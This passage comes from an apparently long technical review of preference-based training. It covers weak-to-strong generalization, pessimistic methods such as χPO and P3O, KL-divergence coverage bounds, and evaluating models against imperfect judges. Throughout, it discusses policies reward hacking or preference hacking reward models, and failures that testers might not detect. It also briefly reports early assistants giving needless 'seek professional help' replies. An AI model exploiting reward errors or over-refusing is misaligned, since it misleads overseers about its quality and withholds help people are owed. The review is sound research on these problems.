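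The coverage theorems do not predict these gains, because they treat the labeller's preferences as the true reward. As Burns and colleagues point out, a student that fitted unlimited labels perfectly would copy every error and have a PGR of zero. The gains occur because students do not learn all of those errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the reward task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

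Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether the gains last when the data change. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from much smaller ones, then tested them on other datasets of the same general kind. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new examples from the harmlessness dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another dataset. In one case the PGR was 1,537.5%, but the ratio had little meaning because the teacher and the ceiling were almost equal.

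Penalizing changes to the student's internal representations raised one student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar helpfulness dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points, but another student trained this way still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on a new dataset. The penalty preserves what the model learned in pretraining, but it is not pessimism, because it does not lower the scores of uncertain responses. Le and colleagues did not train policies either, but a policy optimized against such a reward model would tend to produce unfamiliar responses, so poor transfer is a serious weakness.

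The largest reported gain on preference data is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent a total of 800 hours searching for better methods and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

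One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows that the extra accuracy can come from pretraining knowledge, which the student uses alongside the teacher's labels. The method combines the untrained student's own judgement of each pair with an estimate of when the teacher is likely to be wrong. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, the score improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the weak signal from the model's own judgements.

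The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time, so correct labels guided the search even though the students never trained on them. This search would be impossible on a task without correct labels. The study measured how accurately models judged answers, and the methods it describes were not pessimistic.

### How much a student can gain

Theory gives a strict limit in one simple case. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks with a fixed random first layer, where the student differs from the teacher only in having many more units. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the researchers measure both models' squared error on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. They prove that

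student error ≥ (teacher error)²

The correct answer is a sum of components, and a teacher misses some fraction s of each one on average. The teacher's expected squared error on that component is s. The systematic part of this error is s², and the remaining s(1 − s) depends on the teacher's random units. Stopping the student's training early can remove most of the random part but not the systematic part. The student's error is therefore at least the average of s², which is at least the square of the average s. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the lowest error the student can reach is 0.01.

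This is a capability ceiling, and it depends on the teacher's error rather than a fixed human level. For some targets, stopping training at the right time gets the student within a constant factor of this ceiling, assuming the random features behave as if they were Gaussian. Without early stopping, the student reproduces the teacher. But the stopping time in the theorem depends on the teacher's true error and how complex the correct answer is, and a developer who relies on weak labels may know neither.

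In this model, a network of the teacher's kind with more units could represent everything the student has learned. A pretrained student may have different knowledge. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher while using pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise attributes the gains to the models' complementary knowledge, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies how reward models use such prior knowledge.

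Another line of theory could, in principle, certify a gain without any correct labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's improvement to its *misfit*, meaning how much it disagrees with the teacher after training. Suppose the set of functions the student can represent includes the correct one and is convex, so that it also contains every weighted average of its members. If the student is the member closest to the teacher in squared error, then

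student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit (the student's disagreement with the teacher) is 0.04, the student's error would be guaranteed to be at most 0.06. A developer can measure the misfit on unlabelled examples. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends this kind of result to classification. It notes that the convexity assumption usually fails in practice and replaces it with a weaker one, which adds an error term. If the student cannot represent the correct function, its disagreement with the teacher may be a new mistake.

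## Experiments that vary pessimism or collect new comparisons

Some experiments add pessimism or change its strength, then score the resulting policy with something other than the training reward. Researchers have observed pessimism raising the best score, reducing the decline that follows it, and lowering the best score by keeping the policy too close to the reference.

### χPO against DPO

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4o then judged how often its summaries were better than a baseline's. These are the win rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs:

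| Penalty strength β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best scores of the two methods differ by 0.7 points, which is well within the noise. DPO's win rate peaked about halfway through the first pass, so its true best may be higher than the table shows. Pessimism mainly reduced the later decline but didn't remove it, since χPO also lost 8.5 points by the fourth pass at β = 0.05.

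Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.005 loosens χPO's density-ratio cap, but its best score fell to 52.8%. The cap therefore probably did not limit the score at 0.05.

Comparing the methods at equal β favours χPO, because its objective adds a χ² penalty to DPO's KL penalty. DPO might have declined less with a β above 0.05, the largest value in this experiment, although Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems no value of β gives DPO a result comparable to χPO's. χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a pessimistic version of DPO that drops this assumption.

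### A preference model that works against the policy

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, report a higher peak and no decline. Their method, P3O, starts with a preference model fitted to the comparisons, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Each step updates the policy so that the model rates its responses above those of a running average of its earlier versions. The preference model is also updated to rate the policy's responses lower, with a penalty of strength λ for changing its predictions on responses like those in the data. It can therefore lower its ratings of unfamiliar responses with little penalty. A smaller λ means more pessimism. A second method, PRPO, does the same with a reward model.

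The researchers trained a 770-million-parameter model on Reddit summaries and an 8-billion-parameter model to be a helpful assistant. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared their responses with the reference policy's, in both orders. On summaries, P3O and PRPO levelled off above DPO and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even though the researchers had tuned the KL penalties of DPO and REINFORCE for the best evaluation score. The pessimistic methods used almost no KL penalty (β = 0.00001), and their scores did not decline over 20,000 steps.

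It is unclear how far the pessimistic summarization policies moved from the reference policy. The paper's text describes them as further from it than REINFORCE's, but a figure caption describes them as consistently closer.

The results also depend on the judge's instructions. For summaries, the prompt described a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries". The non-pessimistic methods wrote longer summaries than those in the data, so some of the pessimistic methods' lead may come from length. For the assistant, the standard prompt did not mention length, and Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism, scored about as well against the reference policy as the pessimistic methods. Its responses were 40–50% longer than theirs, and more than half were lists. Under a different prompt, which favored helpful responses that were not too verbose, P3O and PRPO clearly beat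 Nash-EMA.

Gupta and colleagues also show that pessimism about preferences can push a policy towards responses that nobody has compared. Suppose y₁ always beats y₂, and y₃ never appears in the data, so its win rate against either is completely uncertain. The policy plays against an opponent that may choose any response. If the policy always answers y₁, the opponent can answer y₃ and, in the worst case, always win. The highest win rate the policy can guarantee is 25%, which it gets by answering y₁ and y₃ equally often. The pessimistic solution therefore gives an untested response half the time.

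They remedy this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover. The policy can then always answer y₁ and is guaranteed to do about as well as any covered policy. In the language-model experiments, however, they switched off the term that approximates this restriction, because the reference policy was already similar to the one that generated the data. The good results therefore don't test the restricted method directly.

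In a small simulation with three responses, the restricted method did well when the rarely sampled response was bad, but a method without pessimism could do better when that response was good, even with only a little data on it. The minimax results describe the same trade-off.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A developer can also apply pessimism after training, when choosing among sampled answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this using best-of-n sampling on problems with known answers, so the results don't depend on a model judge. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and they used its error as the uncertainty penalty.

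The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 512 samples per problem. A penalty weight of 0 uses only the reward model, and a weight of 1 ignores it. In the "random features" version, the small network learns to predict the output of a random network instead.

| Penalty weight | Reward-model features: peak | At 512 samples | Random features: peak | At 512 samples |
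|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% |

With the reward model's own features, pessimism raised the peak by 3.2 points and removed most of the decline. With random features, it reduced the decline but lowered the peak at every weight. The effect on the peak therefore depends on whether the penalty identifies answers that the reward model overrates. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method for penalizing all departures from the usual distribution equally, which they say rules out some genuinely better answers.

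Using the penalty alone (a weight of 1) works surprisingly well, given that it just picks the most typical answer. It had the highest peak accuracy on two other test sets. On hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, accuracy peaked at 22.9% with the penalty alone, 18.5% with the penalty and reward model together, and 17.3% with the reward model alone. The reward model was evidently unreliable on these tasks, and much of the gain came from ignoring it.

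*Reward-model ensembles* measure uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores, and derives one effective reward for training from that distribution. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, a standard robust version of such a reward is the average score minus a multiple of the variance. According to Gupta and colleagues, the ensembles tested by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reduced reward hacking but didn't fully solve it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake, and they then won't disagree where the mistake occurs.

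*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalizes a response whose features lie far from those of the supervised model's responses. It derives this penalty from a pessimistic objective, which it uses to explain why the penalty mitigates reward hacking. The formula resembles the one for linear rewards in Zhu and colleagues' work, but theirs uses the directions in feature space that the comparisons measured. A penalty based on distance from the supervised model's responses might therefore reject a response such as a₄ in their example, which never appeared in the data even though the comparisons determined its reward well.

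None of these penalties gives a certified lower bound on a policy's true reward. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, tried seven values of λ on summaries and used the one that did best in evaluation. To find out how far a policy exceeds its certified value, an experimenter would need both a valid lower bound calculated from the comparisons and a measurement of the policy's true reward. These experiments estimate the true reward but don't calculate the bound.

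### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Pessimism can also produce good behaviour when the reward contains no useful information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on fixed datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On the hopper task, where a one-legged robot must move forward without falling, these policies often did much better than the policy that collected the data, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward. They found similar results with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

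A small grid world, where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava, shows how this happens. Recording stops early if the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The pessimistic method gives the lowest possible value to whatever might have happened after a recording stopped, so it prefers behaviour that leads to long recordings, and the longest ones end at the key. The agent therefore learns to reach the key with any of the three wrong rewards, while a policy that imitates the data fails.

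Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximizes the reward it is given while staying within the data over the long run. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, the method performs well with any reward. They also warn that the data can be biased against the right behaviour, and that the correct reward may then fail to produce it. Broader data improve the best policy that can be learned from a correct reward, but can also make the method more sensitive to a wrong one.

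This mechanism is weaker when a policy gives a single response, because there are no later steps to survive. If every response has the same reward, the best policy under a KL or χ² penalty is the reference policy. Still, in a similar case, Yu and colleagues' experiment improved accuracy by picking the most typical answer without using the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control, to measure how much of a method's performance comes from the data and pessimism alone. An RLHF experiment could do this by shuffling the preference labels.

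### New responses without new judgements

All the methods so far use a fixed set of judgements, but some sample new responses during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that new responses help even if nobody judges them. It compares DPO, which trains only on the responses in the dataset, with ordinary RLHF, which samples new ones. The paper calls RLHF "online" for that reason, although RLHF collects no new human comparisons.

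"The Importance of Online Data" proves that DPO needs all-policy coverage, while RLHF needs coverage only of policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses and never a third, so DPO's loss depends only on the first two. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the implied rewards of those two might both be 0.01 too low. Each then gets about 90.5% of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which nobody has judged. RLHF avoids this because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples, and the penalty is infinite for a response that the reference policy never gives.

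Song and colleagues prove that DPO's objective can be infinitely bad in such cases. The infinity comes from the KL term, so the loss of reward depends on how bad the third response is. Their method, HyPO, adds to DPO a KL penalty estimated from new, unlabelled responses. It beat DPO on Reddit summaries, with a higher GPT-4 win rate and a lower KL divergence, and did better on general chat benchmarks. So some of the advantage of online training comes from enforcing the KL penalty properly, which requires no new preference data.

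### How new comparisons improve the next round

New judgements can do more, because they also correct the estimated rewards. Kim and colleagues analyse a simple version called on-policy DPO. In each round, the learner samples a batch of response pairs from the current policy, gets a preference label for each pair, and runs DPO on that batch. The updated policy is closer to the target, so it more often gives the responses that matter. The next batch therefore covers the target better, which makes the next estimate more accurate.

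The main steps can be seen in a simplified calculation. Suppose the error r is the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's, the coverage factor is e^r, and the squared error after a batch is 0.004 times the coverage factor. Starting from an error of 7:

| Round | Error before | Coverage factor | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,097 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 8.1 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.069 |
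| 4 | 0.069 | 1.07 | 0.065 |

If all four batches came from the starting policy, the coverage factor would stay at 1,097 and the error would be about 1.05. Reaching 0.065 that way would take about 1,000 batches. On-policy sampling also needs a minimum batch size. With batches one-fifteenth as large, the upper bound on the error after the first round would be 8.1, which is higher than the starting error, so progress would not be guaranteed.

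Kim and colleagues prove that, with their on-policy method, the upper bound on error falls by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the randomness of the labels. To reach error ε with fixed data from the starting policy takes at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where C is the initial coverage factor. The on-policy method needs at most on the order of R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger, ignoring some logarithmic factors. R is an upper bound on the distance between the starting and target parameters. The 1/ε² term remains, but C no longer multiplies it. The target is still the best policy under a KL penalty, so new comparisons don't remove the density-ratio cap that this penalty imposes.

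One experiment ran on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries for five rounds, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs. The control, ordinary DPO, trained for five passes over the first round's data. Judged by gpt-5-mini, on-policy DPO improved substantially, while ordinary DPO levelled off early and then got worse. But on-policy DPO also received five times as many labelled pairs. A control trained on five batches of pairs sampled from the starting policy would have separated the benefit of better coverage from that of more data.

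A second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat, again using a reward model for the labels. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo provides the responses to beat:

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% |
| Ordinary DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
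| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

New labels raised the best score by about 4 points here, without any pessimistic penalty. But new samples don't always prevent a decline. REBEL, a method that trains the policy to match differences in the reward model's scores, peaked at 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5. Its KL penalty is measured from the previous round's policy, so the policy can move further from the original with every round. A version that corrected for this was still improving at round 5, when it reached 44.1%.

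### Limits of fixed data and limits of comparisons

The penalty for poor coverage comes from the choice of responses to compare, not from the use of comparisons. Kim and colleagues show this with a method that draws half its samples from the current policy and half from a distribution designed to measure every direction of the reward well. It needs only two rounds and on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features, with no coverage factor. The samples from the designed distribution can be drawn before training starts. But the method requires rewards that are linear in known features, and people must be able to judge whatever responses the design selects.

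Fixed data are more limiting when people's choices don't follow any reward, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that data that cover only one good policy are then no longer enough. They construct two worlds in which the data cover a best policy well, with a largest probability ratio of at most 2. Every method falls short by at least 1/8 on their measure in at least one of the two worlds, however many comparisons the fixed data contain. Because the worlds differ only in people's preferences, asking people to compare the right pair of responses would distinguish them.

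New comparisons cannot correct a labeler that consistently prefers the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues note that on-policy DPO converges to the labeler's preferences. Their experiments used a fixed reward model as the labeler, so further rounds would bring the policy closer to the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. The separate model judges offer some check on the policy, but they may share those mistakes.

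## Measurements of trained models and what they can certify

The experiments above did not include a coverage bound for the trained models. But researchers have measured how far trained models move from their starting points, and those measurements show roughly what a bound would give.

### A divergence of 25

Ye, Xiong and colleagues write in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) that the average density ratio between the trained and starting policies exceeds exp(25) during RLHF. They cite a figure from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes early Anthropic assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. The figure plots the reward model's score against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so Ye and colleagues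 presumably inferred the density ratio from a divergence of more than 25. In the text of the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues write only that the divergence was typically below 100.

The step from divergence to density ratio is sound. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio, and the coverage coefficient C^π is the average of the ratio itself. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

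C^π ≥ exp(KL(π‖π_ref))

A divergence of 25 therefore means a coefficient C of at least 7 × 10¹⁰. In the best case, χPO's error bound scales as √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would then take about 7 × 10¹² comparisons, ignoring constants, the range of rewards and the size of the model. With 100,000 comparisons, the error term is about 850 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing when such a policy is the comparator.

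The model may still be good. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write the assistant's side of conversations, and crowdworkers preferred their best model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. They warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks, and that model had been trained with several rounds of newly collected comparisons. The training was also not pessimistic. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, so even a divergence of 100 lowered the reward by only 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

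The same divergence also limits the possible gain, but only loosely. Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL for much of training, and guessed that this trend might be an upper bound on reward. Mroueh's later inequality, σ√(2·KL), gives a bound of the same form. At a divergence of 25, it allows a gain of about 7σ over the starting policy.

Ye and colleagues go further, saying that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic cases, so a developer is unlikely to learn the optimal policy from data collected in advance. But the coefficient in their theorem compares how wrong a candidate preference model can be on the optimal policy's responses with how wrong it is on the data. This is not a density ratio, and it can be small for responses that the data never contained, as with a₄ in Zhu and colleagues' example. Their experiments also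 show that offline training can help a good deal without reaching the optimum. On AlpacaEval 2, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 4.6% to 9.4% after training on a fixed set of comparisons, and to 17.7% when the comparisons were refreshed.

### Why the coefficients are so large

More recent measurements range widely. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reports a divergence of 6.76 for a GPT-2 model that DPO had trained to write positive film reviews. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares many pairs of models on 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. It reports divergences in bits per byte, which the table converts to the natural-logarithm units used above. The last row of the table comes from Ye and colleagues.

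| Models compared | KL divergence | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before and after DPO | 6.8 | 860 |
| Small models trained with different random seeds | about 67 | about 10²⁹ |
| Base and fine-tuned models, median of 66 pairs | about 270 | about 10¹¹⁷ |
| Models before and after rounding their weights to 8 bits, median | about 300 | about 10¹²⁹ |
| Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B | 456 | about 10¹⁹⁸ |

Only the first row measures a preference-trained policy on its own responses. Kishino and colleagues used the probabilities that models gave to existing texts to approximate the divergences. Their 66 pairs include every kind of fine-tuning, so the median may well overstate the figure for RLHF. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards the solutions closest in KL to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can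 end up arbitrarily far away.

The rows for random seeds and rounding are the most informative. Two models that differ only in random seed should be about equally good, and rounding a model's weights to 8 bits usually has little effect on its performance. Yet if one model in such a pair supplied the data and the other were the comparator, a density-ratio bound would still be useless. A huge coefficient is therefore poor evidence that a model has become much better or worse.

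Much of the divergence's size comes from the length of the response. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a 1,000-token response reaches 25 if each token contributes 0.025, which corresponds to making that token about 2.5% likelier. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter model with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers. The probabilities had hardly changed at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other.

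They then mixed the models' choices. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy, and a similarly small number of changes in the other direction removed it. The improvement thus depended on a few decisions, whereas the density ratio also accumulates every small shift that makes no difference to the answer. (This training didn't use human comparisons, so the proportions may differ for RLHF.)

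*The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies pretraining with a less fragile measure, the *coverage profile*, which records how often the density ratio exceeds each level instead of averaging the ratio. The paper shows that the profile avoids a spurious dependence on length. The profile can't be estimated in general when one of the distributions is unknown, but a developer who has both models can sample responses and compute the ratios.

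The profile can give a useful guarantee even when the coefficient suggests there is none. Suppose the comparator matches the reference policy except in 0.1% of its answers, which it makes a trillion times more likely. Its coefficient is about a billion. If rewards are between 0 and 1, removing those answers lowers the comparator's value by at most 0.001 and reduces its coefficient to about 1. The learned policy is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as the original comparator. This probably won't help with a divergence of 25, because a ratio that builds up over many tokens is likely to be large for most responses.

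### Testing the trained model

A developer who wants to know how good a finished model is can ask people to judge its new responses. Samples from the model cover it perfectly, with a coefficient of exactly 1. For n independent comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie describe as the foundation of ordinary supervised learning, bounds the gap between the measured and true win rates by

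√[log(2/δ) / (2n)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, this is 1.36 percentage points. A model that wins 57% of them has a true win rate of at least 55.6%. The formula contains nothing about the old data, the size of the network or the distance from the reference policy. As with the intervals in pessimistic training, selection widens the margin: a developer who tests 20 versions and keeps the best needs about 1.8 points.

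So 10,000 new judgements can certify something that 10¹² old ones could not. They certify only a win rate against one chosen opponent, on prompts like those in the test and according to the people who judged it, which is less than a bound on true reward would certify.

Changing the prompts can matter a lot. Some of Bai and colleagues' earlier models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help. If a test contained few such messages, the problem would barely lower the average win rate.

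If 10,000 independent tests turn up no failure of some kind, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model would fail 30,000 times in 100 million prompts. To certify a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

Errors by the judges are harder to deal with, because collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce them. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five model configurations. They scored the responses with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. The 95% intervals calculated from the small model's raw scores were narrow but centred on the wrong number, and in 50 runs they never contained the average of GPT-5's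 scores.

Using GPT-5's scores on a sample of responses to correct the cheap judge brought the success rate of the intervals to about 95%. But a correction learned on one model's responses doesn't always work for another's. For example, the corrected scores for a configuration told to be unhelpful were still too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new model with 50 to 200 trusted labels, and not reporting an absolute score if the check fails. The method needs a trusted judge, and this experiment used GPT-5, which is also a language model, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5's scores were right.

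Bai and colleagues supported their claims about the 2022 assistant mainly with direct tests. Crowdworkers compared versions of the model, and the researchers ran it on benchmarks, including one for truthfulness. They also devised a check for overoptimization that took fewer resources. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one reward model while scoring it with the other. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Bai and colleagues note that both reward models may fail in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a human test.

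### Evaluating a new model on old responses

*Off-policy evaluation* is meant to require no new sampling. Its simplest form is importance sampling, the method described earlier, which reweights old scored responses. Because the probability ratios multiply from token to token, the number of old responses needed can grow exponentially with response length. If each token can become at most 1.001 times likelier, a 1,000-token response can become at most 2.7 times likelier, but if the per-token limit is 1.05, the response can become about 10²¹ times likelier.

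Jiang and Xie give an example in which importance sampling needs far more data than the problem requires. The old policy faced a single situation and chose between two actions by tossing a coin. A modest dataset is enough to estimate how good each action is. But if the new policy always takes the first action for 30 steps, only about one old sequence in a billion matches it, and importance sampling gives every other sequence a weight of zero.

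Methods that estimate the value of each situation avoid the problem when many histories lead to the same situation. In text, the situation is everything written so far, so different openings never lead to the same one. An estimate of a text's value therefore has to rely on a model that generalizes between similar texts, and is only as reliable as that model.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* proposes checks to run before relying on old data. One is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight on each old response. It is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative. The paper suggests requiring:

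- an effective sample size of at least 200;
- a 99th-percentile weight of at most 30;
- a 95th-percentile leverage score of at most 0.5, where a high score marks a data point in a direction of feature space that few others cover.

It calls these practical defaults, not sharp theoretical cutoffs. It also suggests that pessimistic training is appropriate when the estimated coverage coefficient is below 30. Above 100, it suggests that the developer delay deployment until there are more data or the policy is closer to the old one. Even the small GPT-2 model has a coefficient of 860 or more, well above 100.

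Landesberg and Narayan's experiment shows how such checks can go wrong. They used responses from Llama 3.3 70B to evaluate the other configurations, first with raw weights and then with weights smoothed to reduce extreme values. They also counted how many of these responses were typical of the policy being evaluated, meaning that their average per-token probability under that policy reached the level that 90% of its own responses reach.

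| New policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, smoothed | Old responses that are typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The last three policies have effective sample sizes of only 20 to 35 responses with raw weights, below the threshold of 200, but more than 4,000 with smoothed weights. Yet the smoothed estimates put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing stops a few responses from dominating the average, but it can't add the kinds of response that the old model rarely gave. The checks in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* could have the same weakness, because they cap extreme weights before calculating the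 effective sample size. Landesberg and Narayan suggest relying on old responses only if at least 70% of them are typical of the new policy, and only the first row meets that standard.

Unreliable probabilities contributed to the failure, along with poor coverage. The first policy was the same model that produced the data, so its effective sample size should have been 100% even without smoothing, and the shortfall shows that the probabilities were unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan suggest possible reasons, such as mismatched tokens and inconsistent results from the model provider's interface.

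Scoring fresh responses from each policy with the corrected judge ranked the policies correctly 94% of the time. Language model developers can easily generate text, so they seldom need to evaluate a policy without running it. Their main difficulty is obtaining judgements they can trust.

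## What the bounds imply for aligning systems that outperform people

The coverage theorems seem to support a discouraging argument about advanced AI:

1. Guarantees from a fixed set of comparisons reach only the policies that the data cover.
2. The data don't cover behaviour beyond human ability.
3. So training on human preferences cannot produce an aligned system that outperforms people.

Step 1 is roughly right, and *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also treats a coverage assumption as necessary. But Zhu and colleagues measure coverage using features rather than response probabilities, so the data can cover a response that nobody has compared.

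Step 2 can be false. If "beyond human" means better than the answers people wrote, a reference policy may often produce such answers, as the summarization models probably did. If it means better than anything people could write, the data may still cover such answers in a domain where people can judge them, as in the earlier example with a coverage coefficient of 100. Where people cannot judge the output, the labels may no longer reflect the intended reward. Pessimism about sampling error does not correct this, however well the data cover the policy.

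Step 2 can also be true, for instance if the better behaviour needs a long series of choices that the reference policy rarely makes. Step 3 still doesn't follow, because it treats "not guaranteed" as "not attainable". In the two-worlds example, no rule was guaranteed to find the better response, yet the greedy rule found it 81% of the time. The same argument would also wrongly imply that preference training can't improve ordinary chat models. A KL divergence of 25 is enough to make the bounds useless for such a model, but preference training has improved these models.

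### A missing guarantee can still block deployment

The argument keeps most of its practical force without the word "cannot." If a policy turns out to be more capable than anyone could prove in advance, tests will usually show it. For example, a computer may accept its proof, or readers may prefer its new answers. But a failure of alignment may appear only in situations the tests left out, or in a form the judges don't recognize. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make a similar point about human supervisors, who may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster even if they would never take those actions themselves.

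Suppose a new system is worth 0.3 more per task than the one it would replace, but an unknown fraction of its outputs do harm of 1,000 on the same scale. Deploying it is worthwhile only if that fraction is below 0.03%. Ten thousand tests without a failure would just about support that figure at 95% confidence, provided the testers would have noticed a failure. If they wouldn't have, the clean record doesn't show how often the system does harm, and the developer has no good grounds for deploying it even if it is harmless.

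I think this is the strongest version of the argument, but it shows only that the developer needs evidence beyond the original comparisons, which is a narrower conclusion than step 3. New human judgements can supply much of that evidence as long as people can judge the outputs.

Most of the theorems compare the learned policy with the best policy, but the decision whether to deploy also needs a different comparison. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that results stated relative to the best policy cannot separate beneficial outcomes from harmful ones. They compare a system with the *baseline value*, which is the value if nobody deploys an agent. Suppose the best policy is worth 1.0 and a theorem shows that the learned policy is at most 0.3 worse, so it is worth at least 0.7. Deploying it is an improvement if the baseline is 0.5,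 but could make things worse if the baseline is 0.8. A guarantee relative to the reference policy has the same limitation, since nobody has to deploy the reference policy either.

A robot that knocks over a vase also lowers the value below the baseline, so Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. It is typically far below the baseline because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. If the baseline is 0.8 and the orthogonal value is 0.2, an agent that lowers the value to 0.5 has undone half of what people gained by arranging the world this way.

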